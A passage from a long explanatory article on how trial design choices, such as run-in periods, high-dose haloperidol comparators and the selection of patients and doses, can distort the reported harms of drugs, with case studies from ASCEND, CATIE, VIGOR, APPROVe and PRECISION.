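A smaller comparison hints that run-ins hide harm, but chance explains its results at least as well. *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* (Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues, 2019) compared 29 trials that had run-ins with 6 that did not. Antipsychotics multiplied the odds of drowsiness by 2.8 in trials with run-ins and by 3.5 in trials without, and there were smaller differences in the same direction for movement problems and deaths. Hulshof and colleagues conclude that run-ins may have led researchers to underestimate side effects. But the drowsiness figure for trials without run-ins comes from only four trials and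 has an interval from 1.2 to 10.7, and only two of the 29 run-ins used the drug being tested.

### Run-ins on placebo

Trialists mostly defend placebo run-ins by saying that they increase statistical power. People who stop taking their tablets dilute any difference between the groups, and a run-in can identify many of them before the comparison begins.

ASCEND, a trial run almost entirely by post, tested aspirin and fish-oil supplements in people with diabetes. Candidates first took placebo for two months. Mafham, Bowman and colleagues (2019) report in *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* that more than 40% of them were never randomised, mostly because they did not want to continue or did not return a questionnaire. They write that randomising these people straight away would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power".

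A simple calculation supports their claim. The investigators randomised 15,480 people, so about 26,000 must have started the run-in. If the 40% who left had been randomised but taken no tablets, the average effect would have shrunk to 60% of its size. The number of people a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so ASCEND would have needed about 43,000 participants to have the same power. This is an upper estimate, because some of the dropouts would have taken some of their tablets.

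Nobody took the trial's aspirin during ASCEND's run-in, so nobody can have left because it upset their stomach. Selecting people who take their tablets should also make a drug's side effects easier to detect, since missed doses dilute harm just as they dilute benefit. *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) gives a simple formula for this dilution, which assumes that a drug has no effect in people who don't take it. The formula multiplies the trial's relative risk by the share of candidates who reached randomisation, then adds the share who did not.

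They apply the formula to the Physicians' Health Study, which tested aspirin in American doctors. A third of the candidates left during an 18-week run-in. Among those who stayed, aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack to 0.56 times the risk on placebo. Including the dropouts would have raised that figure to 0.71 and raised the number of people who must take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack from 541 to 807. The formula also works for harm. If a hypothetical drug doubled the risk of a side effect in people who took it, the relative risk would be 2.0 in a trial with this run-in and about 1.7 without it.

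A similar British trial without a run-in found no significant benefit from aspirin, with a relative risk of 0.97. Missed tablets can't easily explain all of this contrast, which defenders of run-ins often cite, because the formula only raises the American relative risk to 0.71. Fralick and colleagues suspect that the American doctors started with a different risk of heart attack.

The Physicians' Health Study is also a poor example of a pure placebo run-in, because its candidates knowingly took real aspirin alongside a placebo for beta-carotene, the other substance in the trial. Candidates made ill by aspirin could have left before randomisation, so the run-in may have hidden some of aspirin's side effects while making its benefit easier to see.

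Even a true placebo run-in can lower the absolute rate of harm if the people who leave are less healthy. Rees, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized controlled trials*, studied who left the run-in of a trial of calcium and vitamin D. Most candidates took placebo at this stage, and the rest took calcium. Women with poorer physical health were more likely to leave, but health mattered less among men. People who blamed their tablets for a symptom had 12 to 29 times the odds of leaving.

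Most of those tablets were placebos, so many of these people were probably not reacting to anything in them. They may be the kind of people who would also report side effects on a real drug and stop taking it. If so, even a placebo run-in would lower the number of complaints in both groups of a trial, as in Murphy and colleagues' control groups.

The evidence that run-ins keep people in trials is weaker than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of participants whom investigators lost track of, and about as many people finished the diabetes trials with run-ins as without. This weakens the case for run-ins. It also weakens the criticism of them, because if run-ins barely change how people behave after randomisation, they may change who is in the trial less than critics fear.

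### Run-ins on the tested drug

Individual trials give the clearest evidence that active run-ins can change reported harm. In the larger of two carvedilol trials that Pablos-Méndez and colleagues examine, 67 of 1,197 candidates left the run-in because of adverse events, seven of whom died. After randomisation, 5.7% of patients on carvedilol and 7.8% on placebo stopped because of an adverse reaction, so the drug looked easier to tolerate than placebo.

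Pablos-Méndez and colleagues recalculated the result by counting the 60 nonfatal events from the run-in against carvedilol. The rate became 5.1 per 1,000 patient-weeks on the drug and 2.8 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.73). This is the worst case for carvedilol, because the run-in had no control group and heart failure alone would have caused some of the events. But the drug appears better tolerated than placebo only when the run-in is left out. The survival benefit remains even when the seven run-in deaths are counted against carvedilol, because fewer people still died on the drug than on placebo.

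The smaller trial, in Australia and New Zealand, excluded 27 of its 442 candidates during the run-in because they could not tolerate carvedilol. Afterwards, 14.5% of the carvedilol group stopped because of adverse effects, compared with 6.3% on placebo. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues add all 27 dropouts to the carvedilol group and get 24.4%. This overestimates the rate, because without a run-in about half of the 27 would have been randomly assigned to placebo. Adding only half gives about 20%, still well above the published 14.5%.

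An active run-in can also make the placebo group worse off. Everyone takes the drug during the run-in, so the people assigned to placebo have just stopped it, and any withdrawal effects count as events on placebo. In a trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, patients who switched to placebo after an active run-in fell below their starting level of mental ability. Withdrawal effects alone could make a drug that is hard to stop look safer than it is.

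Defenders of active run-ins reply that the design resembles the close watch doctors keep on patients who start a new medicine. Armitage and colleagues make a similar argument about simvastatin. They call the rate of myopathy in people who can't tolerate the drug "moot" because those people won't take it for long.

Laursen, Paludan-Müller and Hróbjartsson (2019) answer in *Randomized clinical trials with run-in periods* that doctors usually monitor new patients much less strictly than a trial does and are bad at spotting who isn't taking their tablets. They add that the risk of harm matters to everyone who starts a drug. This point seems decisive for early side effects, because someone who faints in the first week has been harmed even if the doctor then stops the drug. The defence is stronger for harms that take years to develop, because people who leave after a month would mostly have escaped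 them.

### CAST and the patients who responded

The best case for an active run-in is CAST, the trial in which drugs that suppress extra heartbeats more than doubled the death rate. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues explain that its run-in closely copied what many heart specialists did in the 1980s. A few weeks after a patient's heart attack, the specialists recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. If they saw many extra beats, they prescribed a drug, repeated the recording, and kept the patient on the drug if the extra beats had become rarer. CAST likewise randomised only patients whose extra beats had become rarer on a drug.

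Because the run-in had selected patients whose extra beats responded to treatment, the deaths occurred in exactly the patients whom specialists thought they were helping. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues think this is why doctors accepted the result so quickly. Had the investigators randomised everyone, specialists could have blamed the result on patients who had not responded, and whom they would have taken off the drug anyway. Picking out the responders afterwards would not have resolved this, because people whose extra beats are easy to suppress may be at lower risk whether or not they take a drug.

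The CAST run-in suited the trial's question of whether patients who respond to the drug should stay on it for years. But it was a bad way to measure the danger of the first few weeks, as the deaths during the screening phase of CAST II later showed.

### How often trials use run-ins, and what they report

Run-ins are rare across medicine but fairly common in the trials that doctors are most likely to read. Laursen and colleagues took a random sample of 470 trials published in 2014 and found run-ins in 25 (5%). They estimate the share was 11% among trials that companies had helped to design or fund and 3% among the rest. None of the 25 run-ins used the drug under test.

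*Prerandomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases* (Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) covered only long drug trials published in the four leading medical journals from 2011 to 2016. Of 262 reports, 48 (18%) described a run-in, and these came from 42 separate trials. In 26 of those trials, candidates took the experimental drug during the run-in, sometimes with a placebo phase as well. In 15 trials, the investigators said they wanted to exclude people who could not tolerate treatment. In the median trial, 77% of candidates completed the run-in, so PARADIGM-HF's loss of a fifth of its candidates was not unusual.

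Readers often can't tell how many people left or why. In Laursen and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 25 reports omitted the number of people excluded, and 18 did not fully explain why they were excluded. Only 20 of Murphy and colleagues' 66 heart trials clearly reported how many people had left because of adverse events. Among the DPP-4 trials with run-ins, 84% gave no reasons for exclusion. The tacrine investigators showed that better reporting is possible. They randomised only 215 of their 632 patients but published the side effects from every phase and reported that 18% of patients withdrew because of them.

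Reporting is no better when a run-in is meant to find people who take their tablets. Davies, Vrijens and colleagues (2025), in *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, reviewed 34 trials that required candidates to take enough of their medicine during the run-in to continue. None published data on how much candidates had taken. Fifteen reported how many candidates they had ruled out, 29% overall, but none of these gave the number ruled out for missing doses.

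Most of these trials measured adherence by counting leftover pills, and the most common pass mark was 80% of doses taken. The typical run-in lasted two weeks. Davies and colleagues calculate that over two weeks of once-daily tablets, a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so investigators could easily have turned away people who would have taken their tablets well enough in the main trial. In eight of the trials, investigators could also use their own judgement about who continued to the main trial.

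## Antipsychotics compared with high-dose haloperidol

Even when a trial's patients are typical, a new drug can look safer than it is if investigators compare it with too high a dose of an older one. Critics say this happened with the newer antipsychotics, such as risperidone, olanzapine and quetiapine. In schizophrenia trials, investigators usually compared them with haloperidol, an antipsychotic widely used since the 1970s. The newer drugs caused fewer movement disorders, and by 2005 they had about 90% of the US market.

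### Why the dose of haloperidol matters

Antipsychotics work mainly by blocking D2 receptors, the sites in the brain where the chemical messenger dopamine acts. Some of these receptors help control movement, so blocking too many of them causes stiffness, tremor, muscle spasms or restlessness, which doctors call *extrapyramidal side effects*.

Siafis, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Antipsychotic dose, dopamine D2 receptor occupancy and extrapyramidal side-effects*, pooled 110 trials with 37,193 participants, most of them comparing fixed doses with placebo. The risk of movement disorders rose steeply once a drug occupied more than about 75–85% of D2 receptors. Most antipsychotics reach their full effect at around 80% occupancy, so the doses that work are close to those that cause movement disorders. Raising haloperidol above 6 mg a day does not, on average, make it more effective, but the risk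 of movement disorders keeps rising.

At 11 mg a day, haloperidol multiplied the odds of a movement disorder by 4.7 compared with placebo. At 30 mg it multiplied them by 7.6, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 18.1. If 5% of people on placebo had a movement disorder, as Siafis and colleagues assume in interpreting these ratios, the rate would be about 20% on 11 mg and 28% on 30 mg. A hypothetical new drug that caused movement disorders in 10% of patients would look half as harmful as haloperidol in a trial that used 11 mg, and about a third as harmful in one that used 30 mg.

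A high dose of haloperidol can also make the new drug look more effective. People with schizophrenia often lose motivation and show little emotion, which psychiatrists call negative symptoms. Haloperidol can stiffen the face and body in a way that looks much like these symptoms, so a drug that merely causes less stiffness may seem to treat them better.

### The doses in 49 trials

Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues (2006), in *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials*, collected trials published before 2005 that compared haloperidol with seven newer antipsychotics. They could find the average haloperidol dose that patients took for 49 of these trials, and they compared those doses with the official recommendations in the United States and Britain.

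| Official recommendation for haloperidol | Daily dose | Trials with an average dose above the range |
|---|---|---|
| US, moderate symptoms | 1–6 mg | 46 (94%) |
| UK, initial treatment | 3–9 mg | 39 (80%) |
| US and UK, severe illness | 6–15 mg | 17 (35%) |

Haloperidol doses fell over time. The average, weighted by the number of patients, was 18.8 mg in trials published from 1988 to 1994, 11.9 mg in the next five years and 11.5 mg from 2000 to 2004. Doses also varied with the drug being compared, from an average of 9.2 mg in the ziprasidone trials to 17.9 mg in the amisulpride trials. Across all the trials, the average patient on haloperidol took about 12 mg, twice the US limit for moderate symptoms, but the highest doses came mainly from small, early trials.

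*Efficacy and tolerability of quetiapine versus haloperidol in first-episode schizophrenia* reports that patients started on 5 mg of haloperidol a day and were taking an average of 14.2 mg by the twelfth week. Two-thirds of the 78 people on haloperidol developed parkinsonism (stiffness, slowness and tremor), compared with none of the 78 on quetiapine. Patients in a first episode may need lower antipsychotic doses than other patients and may be more prone to side effects. But haloperidol's dose can't explain why nobody on quetiapine had parkinsonism. Siafis and colleagues found that quetiapine carries a negligible risk of movement disorders at any dose.

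### Whether the doses reflected practice

Defenders of these trials reply that many psychiatrists prescribed such doses at the time. High doses had become common largely because of uncontrolled studies, and they stayed common even after most randomised trials had found no advantage. Hugenholtz and colleagues accept that audits sometimes find doctors exceeding the recommended doses. *Antipsychotic prescribing patterns in a state psychiatric hospital with predominantly forensic admissions* reports that high-dose treatment was still common in one American hospital.

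Whether the trials' haloperidol doses count as high also depends heavily on the guideline used. The American Psychiatric Association's 2004 guideline gave a range of 5–20 mg a day. Only four of the 49 trials had an average dose above 20 mg, and three of those four dated from 1990 or earlier. By that standard, most investigators gave haloperidol at an accepted dose.

However, Hugenholtz and colleagues found no change in the official US and British dose recommendations since the newer drugs came on the market, so investigators could have known that their doses were high. The recommendations allow higher doses for severely ill patients, but such patients rarely entered these trials, because participants had to be able to give informed consent and investigators often excluded suicidal people.

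The defence works better against an accusation of bad faith than against the criticism of the results. If psychiatrists were giving too much haloperidol, a trial that copied their doses would correctly show that patients did better on the new drug than on their usual treatment, but it would not show whether they needed a new drug or just less haloperidol.

For a long time, there was little evidence for lower doses. Skyscape, a medical reference service, summarises a Cochrane review of 19 trials that compared doses of haloperidol. Doses above 3 and up to 7.5 mg a day caused fewer movement disorders than higher doses, with no apparent loss of effect. However, the comparisons of effectiveness involved only 48 people in one trial and 81 in two others. When *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, a 2026 meta-analysis, included only trials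 designed to compare doses, it found that haloperidol worked best at about 7.5 mg for symptoms such as hallucinations and 6 mg for negative symptoms. Trials that tested a single dose against placebo had almost always used 10 mg or more, which made the best dose look higher than it was.

### What happened to the advantages at lower doses

Hugenholtz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from 2000 of how much the comparator's dose had affected trial results. It pooled 52 trials with 12,649 patients, and most of the trials compared a newer antipsychotic with an older one, either haloperidol or chlorpromazine. Results varied widely, even among trials that compared the same two drugs, and the dose of the older drug seemed to explain the variation.

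In trials that used no more than 12 mg of haloperidol a day, or an equivalent dose of another older drug, the newer drugs no longer relieved symptoms better. Patients on the newer drugs were also no less likely to drop out, which the researchers took as a sign that the newer drugs were no better tolerated overall. The newer drugs still caused fewer movement disorders, though Hugenholtz and colleagues call this remaining advantage modest.

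This was a *meta-regression*, which looks for patterns across trials. Doses were not randomly assigned across trials, so the trials that used high doses may have differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were. A later meta-analysis found no consistent effect of the comparator's dose, so the claim that dose accounts for the newer drugs' greater effectiveness is disputed.

The cut-off of 12 mg was also high. It is twice the US limit for moderate symptoms, and Siafis and colleagues estimate that even 11 mg occupies about 87% of D2 receptors. Some of the advantage that remained at 12 mg or less could therefore have come from too much haloperidol. Probably not all of it did, because the later meta-analysis found fewer movement disorders on the newer drugs even against low doses of haloperidol. The Japanese Society of Neuropsychopharmacology's *Guideline for Pharmacological Therapy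 of Schizophrenia* likewise warns that movement disorders are frequent on haloperidol at doses above 4 mg as well as above 10 mg.

### CATIE and a moderate dose of perphenazine

The US National Institute of Mental Health funded a large trial called the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reports the results. Instead of haloperidol, the investigators chose perphenazine as the comparator, an older antipsychotic that is less potent and has milder side effects. They allowed 8–32 mg a day, a range meant to limit the movement disorders that might have biased earlier trials. The manufacturers donated the drugs and each advised on the dose of its own product, but they had no other part in the design or analysis.

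Between 2001 and 2004, the investigators randomised 1,493 people at 57 American sites to perphenazine, olanzapine, quetiapine or risperidone, and added ziprasidone partway through. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The main outcome was how long patients stayed on their assigned drug, up to 18 months, because people stop an antipsychotic when it fails or when they cannot tolerate it.

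| Share of patients | Perphenazine | Olanzapine | Quetiapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug for any reason | 75% | 64% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Stopped because of movement disorders | 8% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Parkinsonism on a rating scale | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Moderate or severe restlessness (akathisia) on a rating scale | 7% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
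| Abnormal involuntary movements on a rating scale | 17% | 14% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Gained more than 7% of body weight | 12% | 30% | 16% | 14% | 7% |

None of the differences on the three movement scales was statistically significant. Patients on perphenazine stayed on their drug about as long as those on quetiapine, risperidone or ziprasidone. Patients on olanzapine stayed on theirs longest, but the difference from perphenazine was not significant after Lieberman and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons. Many patients on olanzapine also gained weight.

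Still, more people stopped taking perphenazine because of movement disorders. The scales may have missed something that mattered to patients or their doctors. The trial was also too small to rule out a real difference on the scales. For parkinsonism, the relative risk on perphenazine compared with quetiapine was about 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.2.

CATIE also had an exclusion that favoured the older drug, perphenazine. The investigators thought it wrong to give perphenazine to patients who already had tardive dyskinesia, a lasting disorder of involuntary movements that antipsychotics can cause. As a result, 231 of these patients could be assigned only to the newer drugs. For the main outcome, Lieberman and colleagues compared perphenazine with the newer drugs only in patients without tardive dyskinesia, which kept that comparison fair. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*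 discusses whether the exclusion could still have affected the outcome.

The exclusion probably affected some of the movement results. Results on the involuntary movement scale left out people with tardive dyskinesia in every group, but the numbers of patients included in the parkinsonism and restlessness results suggest that the newer drugs' groups still contained them. Antipsychotics had already damaged these patients' control of movement. If they were also more prone to parkinsonism, including them would have raised the newer drugs' rates and made perphenazine look better by comparison.

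CATIE also cannot show how people new to antipsychotics would react. Its participants had first taken one about 14 years earlier on average, and the investigators excluded anyone in a first episode of schizophrenia or with a history of serious reactions to the drugs in the trial.

Critics also questioned the doses. Patients on perphenazine took an average of 20.8 mg a day, which MDedge contrasts with an old community standard of 36–64 mg. CATIE may therefore have given too little of the older drug, whereas the complaint about haloperidol was that trials gave too much. But 20.8 mg is near the middle of the American Psychiatric Association's range of 8–32 mg, and the drug does not seem to have been too weak to work. A quarter of patients stopped perphenazine because it did not help enough, about the same share as on quetiapine, risperidone and ziprasidone. Only olanzapine had a clearly lower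 share, 15%, and its average dose of 20.1 mg was well above the 14 mg usual in American practice.

CATIE changed both the comparison drug and the strength of its dose, so it can't show how the newer drugs would have compared with low-dose haloperidol. But it does show that much of the newer drugs' apparent advantage in movement disorders depended on what investigators compared them with.

### What later analyses found about movement disorders

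A *network meta-analysis* combines direct and indirect comparisons between drugs. For example, if one trial compares drug A with placebo and another compares drug B with placebo, researchers can estimate how A compares with B. The NHS's *Comparative efficacy and tolerability of 15 antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia* describes one that used 212 trials with 43,049 participants to rank the drugs by effectiveness, dropout and major side effects. Siafis and colleagues cite a network meta-analysis as good evidence that newer antipsychotics generally carry a lower risk of movement disorders than older ones, and that the risk differs greatly among the newer drugs.

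Such rankings don't fully resolve the complaint about dose, because many of the trials behind them used haloperidol at 10 mg or more. The fixed-dose results are more useful. Quetiapine and sertindole had almost no effect on the risk at any dose, and olanzapine had very little up to its recommended maximum of 20 mg. But risperidone multiplied the odds by 3.3 at 16 mg, a dose far above the usual range. At that dose it occupies about as many D2 receptors as 11 mg of haloperidol, which multiplied the odds by 4.7. So haloperidol may be somewhat worse even when both drugs block the same share of receptors, although the occupancy figures are estimates and the difference could be due to chance.

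### When newer drugs competed with each other

Once several newer antipsychotics were on the market, companies began testing them against one another. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) gathered the abstracts of 30 such company-sponsored trials. They replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They found that 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which company sponsored them.

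Heres and colleagues then looked for design features that might explain this pattern. Dose was one of the main ones. Janssen, which makes risperidone, sponsored trials that used 2–6 mg a day, while competitors consistently used higher doses and sometimes allowed 12 mg, enough to cause more movement disorders without working any better. Some competitors capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose, a case of dosing the rival too low instead of too high. (A company can also give its own drug at a low dose to limit side effects.)

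How fast investigators raised the dose could also matter, since a slow increase delays a drug's benefit and a fast one can cause side effects. The choice of patients could matter as well. Risperidone had been on sale for years before some of its rivals, but investigators seldom reported whether they had excluded people who had already failed to respond to it. Heres and colleagues also criticised lenient statistical tests of whether two drugs were equally good, and reports that left out side effects typical of the sponsor's drug, such as weight gain on olanzapine.

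They stress that none of this proves the designs changed the results, and they found no sign that sponsors meant to mislead anyone. Most of the problems were subtle, and the industry's trials were often better run than independent ones, which were mostly small. They also note that even the best dose of haloperidol was still uncertain.

A later review suggests that the abstracts may have been more biased than the data. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009) pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that sponsorship and dosage made little difference to the results. But its main outcome was symptoms, so it is weaker evidence against the concern that a rival drug's dose can distort a comparison of side effects.

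Heres and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in which the maker of the rival drug suggests its dose. CATIE's investigators had already asked each company for advice on dosing its drug. This remedy works only if the rival drug still has a maker with an interest in defending it, and an old drug like haloperidol may not have one.

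## Rofecoxib and celecoxib: the choice of dose, comparator and patients

High-dose haloperidol made newer antipsychotics look gentler than they would have beside a lower dose. Testing a drug at a low dose can also make it look gentler, and if nobody knows the comparator's own risk, the result can be very hard to interpret. Both problems arose in assessing the risk of heart attacks and strokes from two painkillers, Merck's rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx) and Pfizer's celecoxib (sold as Celebrex).

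Rofecoxib and celecoxib are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), like ibuprofen and naproxen. About one in eight American adults regularly takes an NSAID (Reed and Nissen, 2019, *NSAID choice*). NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking an enzyme called COX-2. The older ones also block COX-1, which helps protect the stomach lining, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib and celecoxib mainly block COX-2, so they do less harm to the stomach. But COX-1 also helps the body make a substance that promotes clotting, while COX-2 helps make one that opposes it. Blocking only COX-2 might therefore make clots more likely.

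### Heart attacks in a trial about stomachs

VIGOR, the trial that first raised the alarm, studied harm to the stomach and upper gut. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes how investigators randomised 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. Ulcers, bleeds and similar events were about half as common on rofecoxib, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But heart attacks were more common on rofecoxib, affecting 0.4% of people compared with 0.1% on naproxen.

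The dose of rofecoxib in VIGOR was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use, so the trial can't have understated harm by giving too little of the drug. But because the dose was so high, one could still argue that ordinary doses were safe.

The choice of patients, however, could have hidden some harm. The investigators excluded anyone who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year or a stroke in the past two years, and anyone who took or needed aspirin. The aspirin rule was reasonable, since aspirin also causes stomach bleeding and would have blurred the main comparison. But doctors give low-dose aspirin to people at risk of a heart attack, so the rule kept out many of the patients most likely to have one.

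Even so, about 4% of participants had a history, such as an earlier heart attack or angina, that met the FDA's criteria for aspirin, though they weren't taking it. The table uses corrected counts from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice by editors of the journal that had published VIGOR.

| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
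|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 20 | 4 | 5.0 (1.7 to 20.1) |
| Patients who met the criteria for aspirin | 8 | 0 | No upper limit (at least 1.7) |
| All other patients | 12 | 4 | 3.0 (0.9 to 12.8) |

If the aspirin rule had kept out everyone it was meant to exclude, the excess of heart attacks on rofecoxib would have fallen from about 6 per 1,000 patient-years to 3 and would no longer have been statistically significant. Much of the evidence of harm came from a few hundred people who arguably should not have been in the trial.

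The original paper had counted only 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib. Curfman and colleagues write that at least two of its authors knew about the other three more than four months before publication, according to a memorandum obtained by subpoena in lawsuits over the drug. The published counts seem to stop at 10 February 2000, so a cut-off date may explain the gap, but the editors argue that there was ample time to add the missing cases. They also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its submission. The documents establish that some of the authors knew about the missing cases, but don't show why they left them out.

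### Harmful rofecoxib or protective naproxen

We can't tell from a fivefold difference between two drugs which one is responsible. Bombardier and colleagues described it as a lower rate on naproxen, and Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart. This was plausible because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot by blocking COX-1, and the investigators had foreseen that it might prevent some heart attacks.

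If VIGOR had included a placebo group of the same size, four heart attacks in that group would have meant that rofecoxib caused 16, while 20 would have meant that naproxen prevented 16. Ten would have meant that both drugs had an effect. But a placebo group was hardly possible, because people with rheumatoid arthritis would have gone months without their usual painkiller.

For rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%. Aspirin prevented 44% in the Physicians' Health Study, one of the best results for aspirin, and it is hard to believe that naproxen's effect was nearly twice as large. But the confidence interval in VIGOR was so wide that the true relative risk could have been as low as 1.7. In that case, naproxen could have accounted for the whole difference in heart attacks by being about as protective as aspirin.

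Other trials seemed to support Merck. A pooled analysis of 23 rofecoxib trials with more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in heart risk compared with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen. But those patients contributed an average of only about half a year of data. A later meta-analysis, which AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises, counted 52 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 12 in the control groups. The relative risk ranged from 1.04 to 2.93 depending on the comparator. The researchers found no significant protection from naproxen and concluded that rofecoxib raises the risk of heart attack.

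### Rofecoxib against placebo

The placebo group eventually came from APPROVe, a trial in people who did not need a painkiller. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps from growing back. The investigators randomised 2,586 people to three years of placebo or of rofecoxib at 25 mg a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Before randomisation, they gave everyone placebo for six weeks and excluded people who took fewer than 80% of their tablets, which should have made any harm easier to detect.

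In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report that 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The investigators ended the trial about two months early, in September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug.

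Naproxen could not explain this result, so rofecoxib does cause harm at an approved dose. APPROVe could not show whether naproxen also protects the heart. Heart attacks alone were about 2.5 times as frequent on rofecoxib as on placebo in APPROVe, and five times as frequent on rofecoxib as on naproxen in VIGOR. The difference could be due to VIGOR's higher dose, some protection from naproxen, different patients or chance.

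In the first 18 months, clotting events were almost equally common in both groups (22 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo), but afterwards there were 24 on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo. This doesn't show that shorter use is safe, because Bresalier and colleagues made the comparison after seeing the data, and the confidence interval for the early period includes a doubled risk. Heart failure and fluid in the lungs, which affected 17 people on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo, became more common on the drug after only about five months. VIGOR had a median follow-up of nine months and still showed an excess of heart attacks, though at double the dose.

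APPROVe also excluded people with a recent heart attack or stroke, and only about 9% of participants had artery disease with symptoms. In that group, rofecoxib multiplied the risk of a clotting event by 9.6, compared with 1.6 in everyone else. The 9.6 estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 416. If it is roughly right, the exclusions lowered the relative risk as well as the absolute rate.

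### Celecoxib against placebo

Celecoxib had a similar history in polyp trials. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) reports on 2,035 people who took placebo or celecoxib for about three years. Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death from heart or blood-vessel disease occurred in 1.0% of people on placebo, 2.3% on 400 mg a day and 3.4% on 800 mg a day. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the drug early.

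Researchers later pooled six placebo-controlled trials with 7,950 patients. The pooled results in the table come from the review *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*.

| Celecoxib dose | Hazard ratio in the polyp trial | Hazard ratio in the six pooled trials |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg a day | Not tested | Not tested |
| 400 mg once a day | Not tested | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0) |
| 200 mg twice a day | 2.3 (0.9 to 5.5) | 1.8 (1.1 to 3.1) |
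| 400 mg twice a day | 3.4 (1.4 to 7.8) | 3.1 (1.5 to 6.1) |

The evidence of harm is strong at 800 mg a day and weaker at 400 mg. At 400 mg, the result seems to depend on whether people took the dose at once or split it, although the confidence intervals overlap so much that this may be chance. The polyp trial is one of the six pooled trials, so the two columns are not independent. Another review, *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, points out that the pooled trials did not include 200 mg once a day, the dose that 80–90% of celecoxib patients take.

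### PRECISION

After rofecoxib's withdrawal, the FDA let Pfizer keep selling celecoxib but required a trial of its heart safety. *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues, 2016) describes that trial, called PRECISION. Pfizer paid for the trial, helped design it and maintained the database while it ran. The Cleveland Clinic then did the statistical analysis, and the academic authors decided what to publish. Members of the executive committee agreed to take no money from any maker of NSAIDs during the trial.

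The investigators randomised people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to one of three drugs, and analysed 24,081 of them. About 90% had osteoarthritis and the rest had rheumatoid arthritis. Everyone also received a drug to protect the stomach, which probably helped patients on the older NSAIDs more than those on celecoxib.

| | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,072 | 7,969 | 8,040 |
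| Starting dose per day | 200 mg | 750 mg | 1,800 mg |
| Mean dose per day | 209 mg | 852 mg | 2,045 mg |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 188 (2.3%) | 201 (2.5%) | 218 (2.7%) |
| The same events on the drug or within 30 days of stopping | 134 (1.7%) | 144 (1.8%) | 155 (1.9%) |
| Serious stomach or bowel events | 86 (1.1%) | 119 (1.5%) | 130 (1.6%) |

PRECISION was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to rule out celecoxib being worse than its comparators by more than an agreed margin. The hazard ratio had to be no higher than 1.12, and the upper end of its 95% interval no higher than 1.33 among everyone randomised, or 1.40 when the investigators counted only events on treatment. Against naproxen, the main comparator, the hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) among everyone randomised and 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) on treatment. Against ibuprofen, it was 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) among everyone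 randomised and 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02) on treatment.

The on-treatment margin was also originally 1.33. The investigators loosened it, on the advice of the safety board and after consulting the FDA, because recruitment was slow, events were rarer than expected and more people were stopping their drug. Although changing a margin partway through a trial looks bad, celecoxib would easily have met the original one.

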